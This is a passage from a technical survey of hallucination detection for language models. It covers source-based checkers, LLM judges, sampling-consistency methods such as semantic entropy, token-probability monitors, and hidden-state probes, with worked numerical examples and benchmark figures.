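The false support rates are more worrying, because even the best system in the table accepts over a third of the unsupported claims. Retrieval doesn't always help, because a verifier can misread what it finds. Zheng and colleagues give the example "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922". A search returns pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, and the verifier can easily pick the wrong year.

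### Comparison with a supplied source

When the answer should be based on a given document, such as an article to summarize, checking it doesn't require a search for evidence. The document should entail each statement in the answer, meaning that a reader who accepts the document must also accept the statement. An entailment model is a classifier trained to predict whether one text entails another.

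*MiniCheck* (2024) is a well-known example. It takes a document $D_j$ and a sentence $c$, and returns 1 if the document supports the sentence and 0 if it does not. With several documents, the verdict on the sentence is

$$\max_j M(D_j, c)$$

so one supporting document is enough. This rule assumes that no sentence needs facts from two documents at once. It also means that a single unreliable document can validate a false sentence, whatever the other documents contain. A second assumption is that each sentence makes sense on its own, which often fails for sentences that begin with "she" or "this".

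The hardest errors to detect are fluent paraphrases that the source doesn't support. In an example from *MiniCheck*, some airlines blame weather and labour problems, which they say are out of their control. A critic replies, "Weather, I understand. Labor: Come on, airlines, let's get it together." A model's summary states that experts disagree with the airlines about both. The critic agreed with them about the weather, so the summary is wrong, even though nearly every word of it has a basis in the article. A checker that looked for shared words or a similar topic would probably miss the error.

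MiniCheck was trained on data built for such cases. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only in combination, then wrote a document containing all the sentences. Leaving out one sentence usually produced a nearly identical document that no longer supported the claim. The main model, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy on a collection of ten human-labelled datasets without splitting sentences into atomic facts. This is further evidence that fine splitting isn't always worth the extra work.

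A span classifier marks the unsupported words themselves. Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, fine-tuned ModernBERT, a compact model that reads text in both directions, on the human annotations in RAGTruth. Their detector works as follows:

1. It reads the source, the question and the answer as one sequence.
2. It gives every token of the answer a probability of being unsupported.
3. It joins neighbouring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 into spans and highlights them.

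In one RAGTruth example, the source explains that the third quartile separates the lowest 75% of the data from the highest 25%. The model wrote instead that it separates off the "highest 75%", and the annotators marked those two words. The same answer also wrongly calls the median "the middle value of the lower half", but the published annotation doesn't mark it. A classifier trained on human labels is trained to treat unmarked errors like this one as correct.

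On the RAGTruth test set, the larger LettuceDetect model, with 396 million parameters, had an F1 of 79.2% for deciding whether an answer contained a hallucination, with precision of 80.4% and recall of 78.1%. Its F1 for marking which characters were hallucinated was only 58.9%. F1 for whole answers varied by task, from 88.5% on descriptions of businesses written from structured data to 70.2% on question answering and 59.7% on summaries. The detector missed 44% of the summaries that contained hallucinations. Summaries usually rephrase their source heavily, which may partly explain the weaker results on them.

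RAGTruth is in English. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) extends LettuceDetect to Danish and Icelandic using errors that a language model planted. Planted errors are much easier to detect than natural ones, so good scores on such data would not show that the detector works as well in practice.

Both kinds of classifier detect only faithfulness errors, so a falsehood copied from the source gets past them.

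### A second language model as judge

A simpler option is to give the answer to another language model, the judge, and ask whether the answer contains a hallucination. The prompt may include a source or retrieved passages, or the judge may have to rely on what it learned in training. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes judges that give a verdict directly from judges that reason first. Either way, the method depends on the judge knowing enough, or reading the evidence carefully enough, to notice a mistake.

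Without evidence, judges tend to accept too many claims. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, the six models without search accepted between 41% and 97% of unsupported claims. Qwen2.5 7B, the smallest, accepted about 97% on both test sets. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 69% on one and 42% on the other. This is probably because language models learn from similar text, so a judge often accepts the kinds of falsehoods that another model is likely to write.

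Judges that have the source can err the other way and flag too many answers. In the results Kovács and Recski list for RAGTruth, GPT-4-turbo with a simple prompt caught 97.9% of the hallucinated answers, but more than half of the answers it flagged had no hallucinations. The prompting method matters as much as the model. GPT-3.5-turbo with a simple prompt had a recall of 92.3% and a precision of 37.1%. With ChainPoll, which makes the judge reason before its verdict, its recall fell to 40.6% and its precision rose to 54.8%. These are old models and the exact numbers will have changed, but anyone who changes a judge's prompt should expect to measure its errors again.

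A language model also makes the judgment in the third step of FActScore, and Lage and Ostermann tested how much the choice of model matters. They kept the human-corrected atomic facts and changed only the judge. Human annotators had found that Wikipedia supported 58.3% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies. The figure was 60.0% with Gemma as judge, 56.7% with Llama 3.1, 49.7% with Qwen and 78.4% with Olmo. All four judges still ranked the three systems that wrote the biographies in the same order as the humans.

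A judge can be good enough to compare models and still be a poor detector. Lage and Ostermann measure error as the difference between the judge's total score and the human one, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. A judge that wrongly accepted ten claims and wrongly rejected ten others would have an error of zero, even though someone using it to detect hallucinations would get twenty wrong verdicts.

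### Comparing several answers

If there are no documents and no second model, a detector can still ask the same model again. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, start from the idea that a model repeats what it knows but varies what it invents. Their method has three steps:

1. Take the answer to check, and sample $N$ more answers to the same prompt with some randomness. They use $N = 20$.
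2. For each sentence $i$ of the original answer and each sample $n$, ask a language model, "Is the sentence supported by the context above?", with the sample as the context. Set $x_i^n$ to 0 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 0.5 for anything else.
3. Average the results:

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$$

A score near 1 suggests a hallucination. Suppose the sentence is "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910", and of 20 samples, 15 give 1911, three give 1910 and two don't mention the year. Only three samples support the sentence, so its score is 17/20, or 0.85.

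The two samples without a year count against the sentence as much as the 15 that contradict it, so a true but minor detail that most samples leave out will look like an invention. Another version of SelfCheckGPT reduces this problem by using an entailment model to estimate the probability that each sample contradicts the sentence, ignoring the "neutral" category, and then averaging these probabilities.

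Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 passages that GPT-3 wrote about people and other subjects from Wikipedia. Annotators found some inaccuracy in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. SelfCheckGPT detected these sentences better than methods based on GPT-3's token probabilities. The test was favourable to SelfCheckGPT because GPT-3 invented a great deal. Belikova and Rykov call consistency an indirect proxy for factual support. It can mislead when a model words a true answer so differently each time that the comparison fails, or when the model repeats a false answer.

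Tan, Sun and colleagues (*Too Consistent to Detect*, 2025) studied the second case. They call an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning. For each combination of four models and two question collections, they built one test set with self-consistent errors and one with errors that varied between samples. Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement in meaning among the samples, had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones.

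The low figures follow almost directly from the definition of self-consistent errors. Every wrong answer in that test set has perfect agreement, while some correct answers don't, so the correct ones look more suspicious. More importantly, self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly as Qwen and Llama models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, while errors that varied between samples became much rarer. If newer models follow the same pattern, sampling will miss a growing share of the errors that remain.

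Different models seem to make different self-consistent errors. When Qwen2.5 14B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer to a question, Llama 3.1 70B also repeated that answer in only 9.6% of cases. A detector could therefore compare answers from two models instead of sampling one repeatedly. This should catch many errors that come from one model's training, but not misconceptions that both models learned.

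### Stated confidence

The method that takes the least computation is to prompt a model to rate its confidence in its answer and treat a low rating as a warning. This adds only a few words of output. It assumes that the model can estimate its own reliability and express that estimate accurately in words, which is doubtful when the model has just written something false.

EAVer's confidence labels give some evidence, although they describe a verifier's confidence in checking another model's claims. The final verdicts were right for 85.1% of high-confidence claims, 67.3% of medium-confidence claims and 80.4% of low-confidence claims. Search partly explains why verdicts were more accurate for low-confidence claims than for medium-confidence ones. Low-confidence claims often contain rare names or technical terms, which make search queries precise, while medium-confidence claims tend to produce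 vague queries. Search affects the high-confidence figure less, but about one in seven of those verdicts was still wrong.

P(True), a related generation-level method, uses the probability the model assigns to "True" when it judges its own answer. In tests by Tan and colleagues, its AUROC was 0.67 to 0.85 on varying errors and 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent ones. It did better than semantic entropy on the self-consistent errors, but a model that consistently gives a false answer will usually also judge that answer to be true. Confidence that the model states in words probably has the same weakness.

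### Advantages of working from text

An output-level detector can work with any model, including a closed one that returns only text. Claim verifiers and entailment models can check a document even when the model that wrote it is unknown. SelfCheckGPT requires more access because it has to send the prompt to the same model again.

Claim verification can also bring in facts that no model has learned, such as the minister's resignation in the earlier example, but only if the verifier searches for them. A system like EAVer, which skips the search when its confidence is high, could confirm from memory that the old minister is still in office.

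Finally, the detector can show its evidence. A user who sees "1910" highlighted beside a passage that gives 1911 can check the claim in seconds, and can overrule the detector if the passage is about a different prize. A risk score from token probabilities or hidden states comes with no such evidence. The evidence must be relevant, though. Min and colleagues found that PerplexityAI's citations had little correlation with factual precision, so a link beside a claim does not remove the need to check that the linked page supports it.

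## Monitoring token probabilities during generation

Unlike a text checker, a detector based on token probabilities needs nothing to compare them with, and it can run before the reader sees any of the output. Such detectors are the earliest and most studied kind, according to the survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), and researchers usually use them as baselines. They all assume that a model that lacks a fact will spread its probability over several candidates.

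### The basic scores

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Saudi Arabia and the model answers "The capital is Jeddah." The probabilities below are invented. When the model generates the name, the candidates are Jeddah (0.40), Riyadh (0.35), Mecca (0.15) and Medina (0.10). Every other step has only one alternative token.

| Token | Probability | Log-probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.33 |
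| capital | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| is | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| Jeddah | 0.40 | −0.92 | 1.25 |
| . | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.20 |

The log-probability of the token $w_t$ at step $t$ is $\ln p_t(w_t)$. It is zero for a certain token and falls as the token becomes less likely. Perplexity turns the average log-probability of an answer with $N$ tokens into one number:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p_t(w_t)\Bigr)$$

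The log-probabilities here add up to −1.14, so the perplexity is $e^{1.14/5}$, or about 1.26. An answer in which every token had probability 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary at one step:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\ln p_t(v)$$

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. The entropy at the name is 1.25 nats whether the model picks Jeddah or Riyadh, because the formula doesn't depend on the choice. A monitor can therefore compute it before the model picks the name.

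Length-normalised entropy covers all the answers the model might give. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, developed it for machine translation and speech recognition, using several models together. Hallucination detectors usually apply it to one model. They sample $S$ answers and average the negative log-probability per token, where $L^{(s)}$ is the length of answer $y^{(s)}$ to the question $x$:

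$$\hat{H} = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{1}{L^{(s)}}\ln P\bigl(y^{(s)} \mid x\bigr)$$

If three samples name Jeddah, Riyadh and Mecca in otherwise identical sentences, their values are 0.23, 0.26 and 0.43, and the average is 0.30 nats per token. Malinin and Gales also give a version that averages the entropies $H_t$ instead. This version may be more stable with few samples because it uses the whole distribution at each step, so it depends less than the formula above on which answers are sampled.

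Without the division by length, long answers would look doubtful just for being long. But Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that the division has little theoretical justification. It amounts to assuming that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones. It also makes a single doubtful token harder to detect in a long answer. If the same doubtful "Jeddah" appears in a 20-token answer whose other tokens all have probability 0.95, perplexity falls from 1.26 to 1.10, although the name is no more reliable. Using the lowest log-probability in the answer avoids this, since it is −0.92 in both cases.

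Names that span several tokens raise the same problem on a smaller scale. For a display that colours doubtful words, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) averages the log-probabilities of a word's tokens and uses one minus the exponential of that average as the word's uncertainty. If "Jeddah" is split into "Jed", with probability 0.40, and "dah", with probability 0.99, its uncertainty is 0.37. Multiplying the two probabilities instead would give an uncertainty of 0.60. Averaging lowers the uncertainty because "dah" is nearly certain after "Jed", even though that doesn't make the name more likely to be correct.

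### Doubt about words and doubt about facts

The more basic weakness is that a token may have a low probability for reasons unrelated to the fact being stated. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) distinguishes three things a model can be unsure of at any step: what kind of claim to make next, how to word it, and which piece of information to give. Only uncertainty about the information matters for fact-checking, and the other two add noise.

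Suppose the model has written "Marie Curie was born in" and the candidates are "1867" (0.50), "Warsaw" (0.35), "Paris" (0.10) and "Warszawa" (0.05). If it picks "Warsaw", the token's probability of 0.35 looks worrying. But half of the total probability went to giving a year instead of a place, and some went to the Polish spelling. The paper's remedy, Claim-Conditioned Probability, asks how likely the chosen meaning is among claims of the same kind:

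$$P(\text{meaning} \mid \text{kind of claim}) = \frac{P(\text{meaning})}{P(\text{kind of claim})} = \frac{0.35 + 0.05}{0.35 + 0.05 + 0.10} = 0.80$$

The model gives Warsaw a fairly high probability after all. The first equality assumes that each meaning belongs to only one kind of claim. The method also needs a way to decide which candidates mean the same thing, so it can't work from the probabilities alone.

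### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy accounts for differences in wording across whole answers. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it. Most later work uses the version that Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024).

It follows from a standard identity. Let $Y$ be the exact wording of an answer and $C$ its meaning. The wording determines the meaning, so the entropy of the wording splits into two parts:

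$$H(Y) = H(C) + H(Y \mid C)$$

The last term is the uncertainty about how to phrase an answer once its meaning is fixed. It doesn't help detect errors, so semantic entropy drops it and keeps $H(C)$. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over wordings is 0.94 nats. Merging the two Paris answers reduces it to 0.33 nats, so about 0.61 nats came from phrasing alone.

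Nobody can list every possible answer, so Farquhar and colleagues estimate the quantity from samples:

1. They sample ten answers to the question, with enough randomness for the model to vary.
2. They group answers that entail each other in both directions. The question is part of the comparison, because "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" only as a reply to the right question. A new answer needs comparing with just one member of each existing group.
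3. They estimate the probability of each group $C_i$ and compute

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_i P(C_i)\,\ln P(C_i)$$

Take five samples about Saudi Arabia. Three say in different words that the capital is Riyadh, one says Jeddah and one says Mecca. Counting gives the groups probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so

$$\text{SE} = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 0.95 \text{ nats}$$

If all five samples had named Riyadh, each in different words, they would form one group with probability 1, and the semantic entropy would be 0. Entropy computed over wordings would be $\ln 5$, or 1.61 nats, the maximum for five samples.

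This is the discrete version, which needs only text. The generation-level version weights each sample by its length-normalised probability, adds up the weights in each group, and rescales the totals to sum to 1. Suppose the three Riyadh answers have weights of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the Jeddah answer 0.3 and the Mecca answer 0.2. The groups then have probabilities of 0.78, 0.13 and 0.09, and the semantic entropy falls to 0.67 nats because weighting by probability gives Riyadh a larger share than counting answers does.

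The weighting seems to add little. Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions and report that the two versions perform similarly. The weighted version had an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for ordinary entropy over length-normalised answers. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with three models and four question sets. Length-normalised entropy averaged 0.62 to 0.66 depending on the model, while both versions of semantic entropy averaged 0.75 to 0.77. On biomedical questions, length-normalised entropy scored only 0.47 with one model, slightly worse than guessing. The labels in that comparison came from word overlap with a reference answer, a crude test of truth, but the gap is large and semantic entropy did better in both studies.

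The grouping step can fail. When asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, a model gave "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. All were right, but the software put the two forms in separate groups, so the answer looked uncertain. Li and colleagues' benchmark includes SAR, a softer alternative to grouping that weights samples by how closely they relate in meaning.

Semantic entropy also measures uncertainty about the question more than about a particular answer. In the Saudi example, the score is 0.95 whether the user sees Riyadh or Jeddah, so a correct answer can be scored as uncertain because other sampled answers differ from it. The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are wrong answers that vary arbitrarily with the random seed, so it does not cover the self-consistent errors described in the previous section.

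To check long answers, Farquhar and colleagues split biographies into claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. If they had resampled the next sentence of a biography, one sample might have described the person's family and another their job, and that difference would not indicate whether either fact was correct. On 150 claims from GPT-4 biographies of 21 people, their method did better than asking the model whether each claim was true. But it needs several extra answers for each claim, so it is poorly suited to checking text while the model is still writing.

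### Reading the sequence of probabilities

A live monitor usually has only one answer to work with and must find where that answer goes wrong. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, studied how the hallucination signal changes from one token to the next. They took the human-annotated hallucinated spans in RAGTruth, recomputed the token scores of four open models that had written the answers, and sorted the hallucinated tokens by position within their span. They measured how well entropy and similar scores separated the hallucinated tokens at each position from ordinary tokens.

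Entropy had an AUROC close to 0.8 on the first token of a span. On later tokens, every score tested was only slightly above 0.5. This makes sense, because once a model has generated the start of a wrong name, the rest is easy to predict. The typical span was six to eight tokens long, so a detector that judges each token by its own entropy would perform poorly on most of the span. Even on first tokens it is unreliable, because the results varied heavily from one response to another.

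One remedy is to use evidence from earlier words when judging each new one. Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, found that in RAGTruth the chance that a word is hallucinated is 0.6% after a correct word and 90.2% after a hallucinated one. Itkin trained a small recurrent network, which passes information from each word to the next. Its inputs were features of the text, entailment scores and the probabilities that another model assigned to each word. The network's AUROC was 0.840, compared with 0.730 for a classifier that judged each word separately.

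Two details make this weaker evidence that token probabilities help. With text features alone, the network reached 0.832 in a single run, and adding all the other signals raised that to 0.845. The F1 at the standard threshold was also only 0.24, because just 5.6% of the words are hallucinated.

Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, rely entirely on probabilities. They treat an answer as a time series, like a recording from a sensor:

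1. For every token, HALT takes 20 log-probabilities, one for the token in the answer and 19 for the leading alternatives.
2. It adds five calculated features: the average of the 20 values, the rank of the chosen token, the entropy with and without that token, and the change since the previous step in the uncertainty between the chosen token and its strongest rival.
3. A recurrent network with about 5 million parameters reads the series forwards and backwards.
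4. The network averages its output over the 15% of positions with the strongest response and converts the result into one risk for the whole answer.

The last step is a sensible answer to dilution, since a doubtful name no longer has to compete with every ordinary word around it.

Shapiro and colleagues trained HALT on about 60,000 labelled answers and tested it on ten kinds of task. The table shows macro-F1 in percent. LettuceDetect is the smaller version of the span classifier from the previous section. The text classifier has a similar design but was trained on the same answers as HALT. None of the detectors was trained on mathematics or code.

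| Task | Perplexity | LettuceDetect | Text classifier | HALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 28.3 | 77.3 | 71.0 | 74.1 |
| Summarization | 24.5 | 59.7 | 59.6 | 66.9 |
| Mathematics | 44.1 | 41.8 | 54.1 | 72.7 |
| Code | 43.1 | 38.1 | 46.2 | 47.7 |
| All ten tasks | 34.0 | 64.0 | 61.9 | 67.0 |

The comparison with the text classifier is the most informative, because both detectors were trained on the same data and differ only in the signal they use. HALT's advantage is largest on tasks that neither was trained on. On code, however, the entropy over the rejected candidates, which needs no training beyond setting a threshold, scored 66.7, well above HALT.

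Shapiro and colleagues also conclude that the order of the probabilities matters, since the best classifier using summary statistics scored only 43.0 overall. That gap probably overstates how much order matters. Random guessing in proportion to the labels would have scored 50.7, so badly placed thresholds, as well as missing information, may have lowered the summary classifiers' scores.

The answers came from many sources, and the researchers ran them all through Llama 3.1 8B to get the probabilities. HALT was therefore detecting text to which Llama assigned low probability, which is different from detecting the original writer's uncertainty. When Llama wrote the answers, HALT's AUROC was 0.90 on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, but 0.65 on conversational questions and 0.59 on summaries. Another paper reports 0.55, 0.78 and 0.47 for semantic entropy on the same three sets,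 so neither method is a safe default.

HALT doesn't transfer well between models either. The detector trained on Llama's probabilities fell from 67.0 to 54.0 when tested on Qwen's, not far above random guessing. Training a new detector takes minutes on a single graphics processor, so this is mostly an inconvenience for anyone with labelled answers.

The bigger obstacle to live monitoring is that HALT processes the answer backwards from the end as well as forwards. A forward-only version scored 60.0, but only when given the complete answer. Shapiro and colleagues leave detection during generation to future work.

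### Acting before the answer is finished

A monitor that finds high entropy after "The capital is" can intervene before the model generates "Jeddah". It can stop the model there, which leaves the user with half a sentence. It can replace the sentence with "I don't know". It can pause, search for the capital of Saudi Arabia, add what it finds to the prompt and let the model continue. Or it can change which token the model picks without changing the prompt.

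Retrieval is the only one of these that can supply a fact the model never learned. Rewriting has to work with what the model already has. *Token-Guard* (2026), for example, scores each candidate token $a$ by mixing two quantities:

$$F(a) = \lambda\,\cos(h_a, \bar{h}) + (1 - \lambda)\,P(a)$$

Here $P(a)$ is the token's probability, $h_a$ is its hidden state, $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state of the text so far, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The system rejects candidates below a threshold, repairs weak passages and prunes poor continuations. Both terms favour tokens that fit what the model was already going to write. In the example, Jeddah would score higher than Riyadh unless it fitted the earlier text less well.

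How early an alarm must come depends on what it is used for. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026), a monitor that reads hidden activations during writing, raises its alarm about 1.2 tokens after an error begins. Stopping there avoids generating an average of 18 further tokens, but a wrong name may already be on the screen unless the system displays text with a slight delay. Waiting for more of the answer may not help much. *DRIFT* (2026), another hidden-state detector, scored only 4.9 AUROC points higher with the whole answer than with 5% of it.

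Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HALMES*, built one of the more complete systems for deciding when to intervene. It works on models that describe images, and it reads attention instead of token probabilities, but a probability monitor would face the same decisions. The intervention is contrastive decoding. The model processes the real input and a distorted copy, such as a blurred image, and the system subtracts some of the distorted scores $z'$ from the real ones $z$ before choosing a token:

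$$p = \text{softmax}\bigl((1+\alpha)\,z - \alpha\,z'\bigr)$$

If an object stays likely when the image is barely visible, the model is probably predicting it from learned patterns rather than from the image, and the subtraction lowers its probability. The softmax function turns the scores back into probabilities, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the subtraction. Earlier systems applied the subtraction at every token, which sometimes made correct descriptions wrong.

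HALMES switches the intervention on and off. At each step, a small classifier takes attention measurements from the last few tokens and returns a risk between 0 and 1. The intervention starts after the risk has stayed above a high threshold for a set number of steps, and ends after it has stayed below a lower threshold for a set number. For example, with a single threshold of 0.70 and no waiting, risks of 0.72, 0.68, 0.71, 0.66 and 0.73 would switch the intervention on or off at every token. With thresholds of 0.70 and 0.60, an intervention that was already running would stay on, because the risk never falls below 0.60.

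The evidence that the second threshold helps is weak. In a calibration test with a single threshold, 41% of descriptions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image. With two thresholds, the figure fell to 31% when they were 0.10 apart, but rose to 45% when they were 0.05 apart and 46% when they were 0.15 apart. Much of this variation may be due to chance.

The evidence for choosing when to intervene is better. HALMES intervened at about 70% of steps, and 32.4% of its descriptions contained an invented object. When Hu and colleagues intervened at a random 70% of steps instead, 36.9% did.

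It is less clear whether to intervene at all, because an intervention improved by a monitor can still produce more hallucinations than no intervention. Hu and colleagues combined HALMES with five kinds of contrastive decoding and tested them on the AMBER benchmark. With Qwen3VL-8B, every combination produced hallucinations in more descriptions (37% to 40%) than leaving the model alone (35% to 36%). With InternVL3.5-8B, most combinations helped.

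### How false alarms accumulate

A detector that checks a finished answer makes one decision. A live monitor makes a new one at every name or every token, and each is another chance to be wrong. If the false alarm rate per check is $a$ and the $n$ checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - (1 - a)^n$$

If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of correct names, the chance of at least one false alarm in an answer containing 50 correct names is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%. Keeping that chance down to 1% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.02% per name. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) makes the same calculation for a monitor that checks every token and gets a rate of roughly 0.01% per token for answers of about 120 tokens.

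Real checks are rarely independent. If an answer mentions the same unusual surname ten times, the monitor will probably be right about most of the mentions or wrong about most of them. Successive checks can also share data, and *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) explains that overlapping windows produce strongly correlated results. If we don't assume independence, the chance of at least one false alarm across 50 names is between 1%, if all the false alarms coincide, and 50%, if no two ever do. That paper sets its thresholds by simulating the whole monitoring process, which is safer than relying on the formula.

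A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but catches fewer errors, or catches them later. Many monitoring systems ease this tradeoff by adding up weak evidence over several steps before raising an alarm. Snel and Oh's result suggests that this would help little with entropy alone, because most of the evidence arrives with the first wrong token.

The effect of a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. If 20 answers contain 50 names each, and one of those thousand names is false, a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate raises about ten false alarms. If each alarm only highlights a word, readers see ten needless highlights. If each alarm starts a search, the system runs ten unnecessary searches. But if an alarm stops the answer, the monitor cuts short seven or eight of the 19 correct answers to catch at most one false name.

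## Reading the model's hidden states and attention

A model's last layer mainly serves to predict the next token, while earlier layers may hold information about a sentence's meaning that is hard to find in a list of likely tokens. A detector can read those layers directly, but a hidden state is thousands of unlabelled numbers, so the detector has to learn from examples which of them help detect hallucinations.

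### Building a probe

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from a hidden state. Someone who wants a probe for a particular model can build one as follows:

1. Put several thousand questions to the model and save its answers.
2. Label each answer as correct or hallucinated, for instance by comparing it with a reference answer.
3. Run each answer through the model and record the hidden state at one layer and one token, such as layer 20 and the last token of the answer.
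4. Fit a logistic regression that turns this state into a risk between 0 and 1.
5. Choose a threshold on labelled answers that played no part in the fitting.

If $h$ is the hidden state, the risk is

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $w$ holds one weight for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a constant. Take a hidden state of only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), with weights (0.8, −0.3, 1.0) and $b = -1$. The sum is 1.6 + 0.3 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.4, so the risk is about 0.80. Fitting means finding the $w$ and $b$ that minimize the average of

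$$-\bigl[y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\bigr]$$

over the training answers, where $y$ is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far a state lies along it. It works only if hallucinated answers tend to lie further along some direction than correct ones.

There is no rule for choosing the layer, so researchers usually try several and keep the one that does best on validation data. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, the best layer was usually between the middle and the end of the network. For probes that read the state after the answer, the median best layer was 25 of 36 in Qwen3 8B and 57 of 64 in Qwen3 32B. The paper's method also inserts a few trainable vectors into the model's input and trains them together with the probe. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, this raised AUROC from 0.755 to 0.868 with the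 largest model. Training is much slower, though, because every update requires running the whole model instead of reusing saved states.

### SAPLMA

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, explain why a model's hidden states might register an error that the model has just made. The model commits to one token at a time, so it can process a claim as a whole only after completing the sentence. For example, it may write "Pluto is the smallest" because people used to call Pluto the smallest planet, and then finish with "dwarf planet in our solar system". Each word is a plausible continuation, but the completed sentence is false.

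Their detector, SAPLMA, was an early test of this idea. They built 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, mostly from tables. For example, the table of chemical elements gives the true statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and replacing the number with one from another row makes it false. They fed each statement to a model, recorded the hidden state at its last token, and trained a small neural network to predict from that state whether the statement was true. They always tested the network on a topic missing from its training data, so it couldn't rely on learned facts such as which cities are in which countries.

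With Llama 2 7B, average accuracy was 83% at the middle layer, ranging from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. With the weaker OPT 6.7B, it was 71%. Asking OPT directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt, gave 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Those statements came from Azaria and Mitchell, but a hallucination detector has to judge what the model writes. When they tested SAPLMA on 245 sentences that OPT had generated, accuracy fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer. The classifier accepted too many sentences as true. A higher threshold, set using some labelled examples, raised the best layer's accuracy to 71%. OPT's hidden states did contain a signal about its errors, but GPT-4, a stronger model that saw only the text, judged 84% of the same sentences correctly.

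### Probing for disagreement instead of error

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) train a probe without labelling answers as right or wrong. The probe predicts semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. For each training question, they save a hidden state from one answer, sample ten more answers and compute the semantic entropy. They then split the questions into "high" and "low" groups at the point that makes the values within each group as similar as possible. If five questions have entropies of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 1.3 and 1.5, the split falls between 0.2 and 1.3. The probe, a logistic regression, learns to predict a question's group from the saved hidden state.

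The probe needs sampled answers only during training. Afterwards it needs one answer, or none if it reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Computing semantic entropy itself makes generation take five to ten times as much computation. Kossen and colleagues report that their probes transfer to new tasks better than probes trained on correctness, but are less accurate than the sampling methods they imitate. They suggest that semantic entropy is easier to read from hidden states because it is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the outside world. This is plausible, but it also means that even a perfect probe of this kind would assign a low risk to a false answer that the model repeats every time.

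Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, keep the repeated sampling but compare the answers' hidden states instead of their words. They sample $K = 10$ answers and take the middle-layer state at the last token of each. From these they compute a $K \times K$ covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how similar each pair of states is. The resulting EigenScore is the average logarithm of the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of this matrix, after adding a small constant $\alpha = 0.001$ to its diagonal:

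$$E = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i$$

For example, suppose we have two answers and scale their states so that each has a variance of 1. If the states are identical, the eigenvalues are 2.001 and 0.001, and the score is −3.1. If the states are uncorrelated, both eigenvalues are 1.001 and the score is about 0. A higher score therefore means more varied answers. Unlike semantic entropy, this method doesn't use a separate model to decide which answers mean the same thing, a step that sometimes fails.

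In Chen, Liu and colleagues' tests on older Llama and OPT models, EigenScore beat perplexity and a measure of word overlap on three of four question sets. Perplexity did best on TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long. EigenScore also measures agreement, so it can miss errors that the model repeats. To help catch these, they add a step that clips the highest and lowest 0.2% of values in the second-to-last layer. They argue that this makes the model less overconfident and its answers more varied.

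### Attention to the source or reliance on memory

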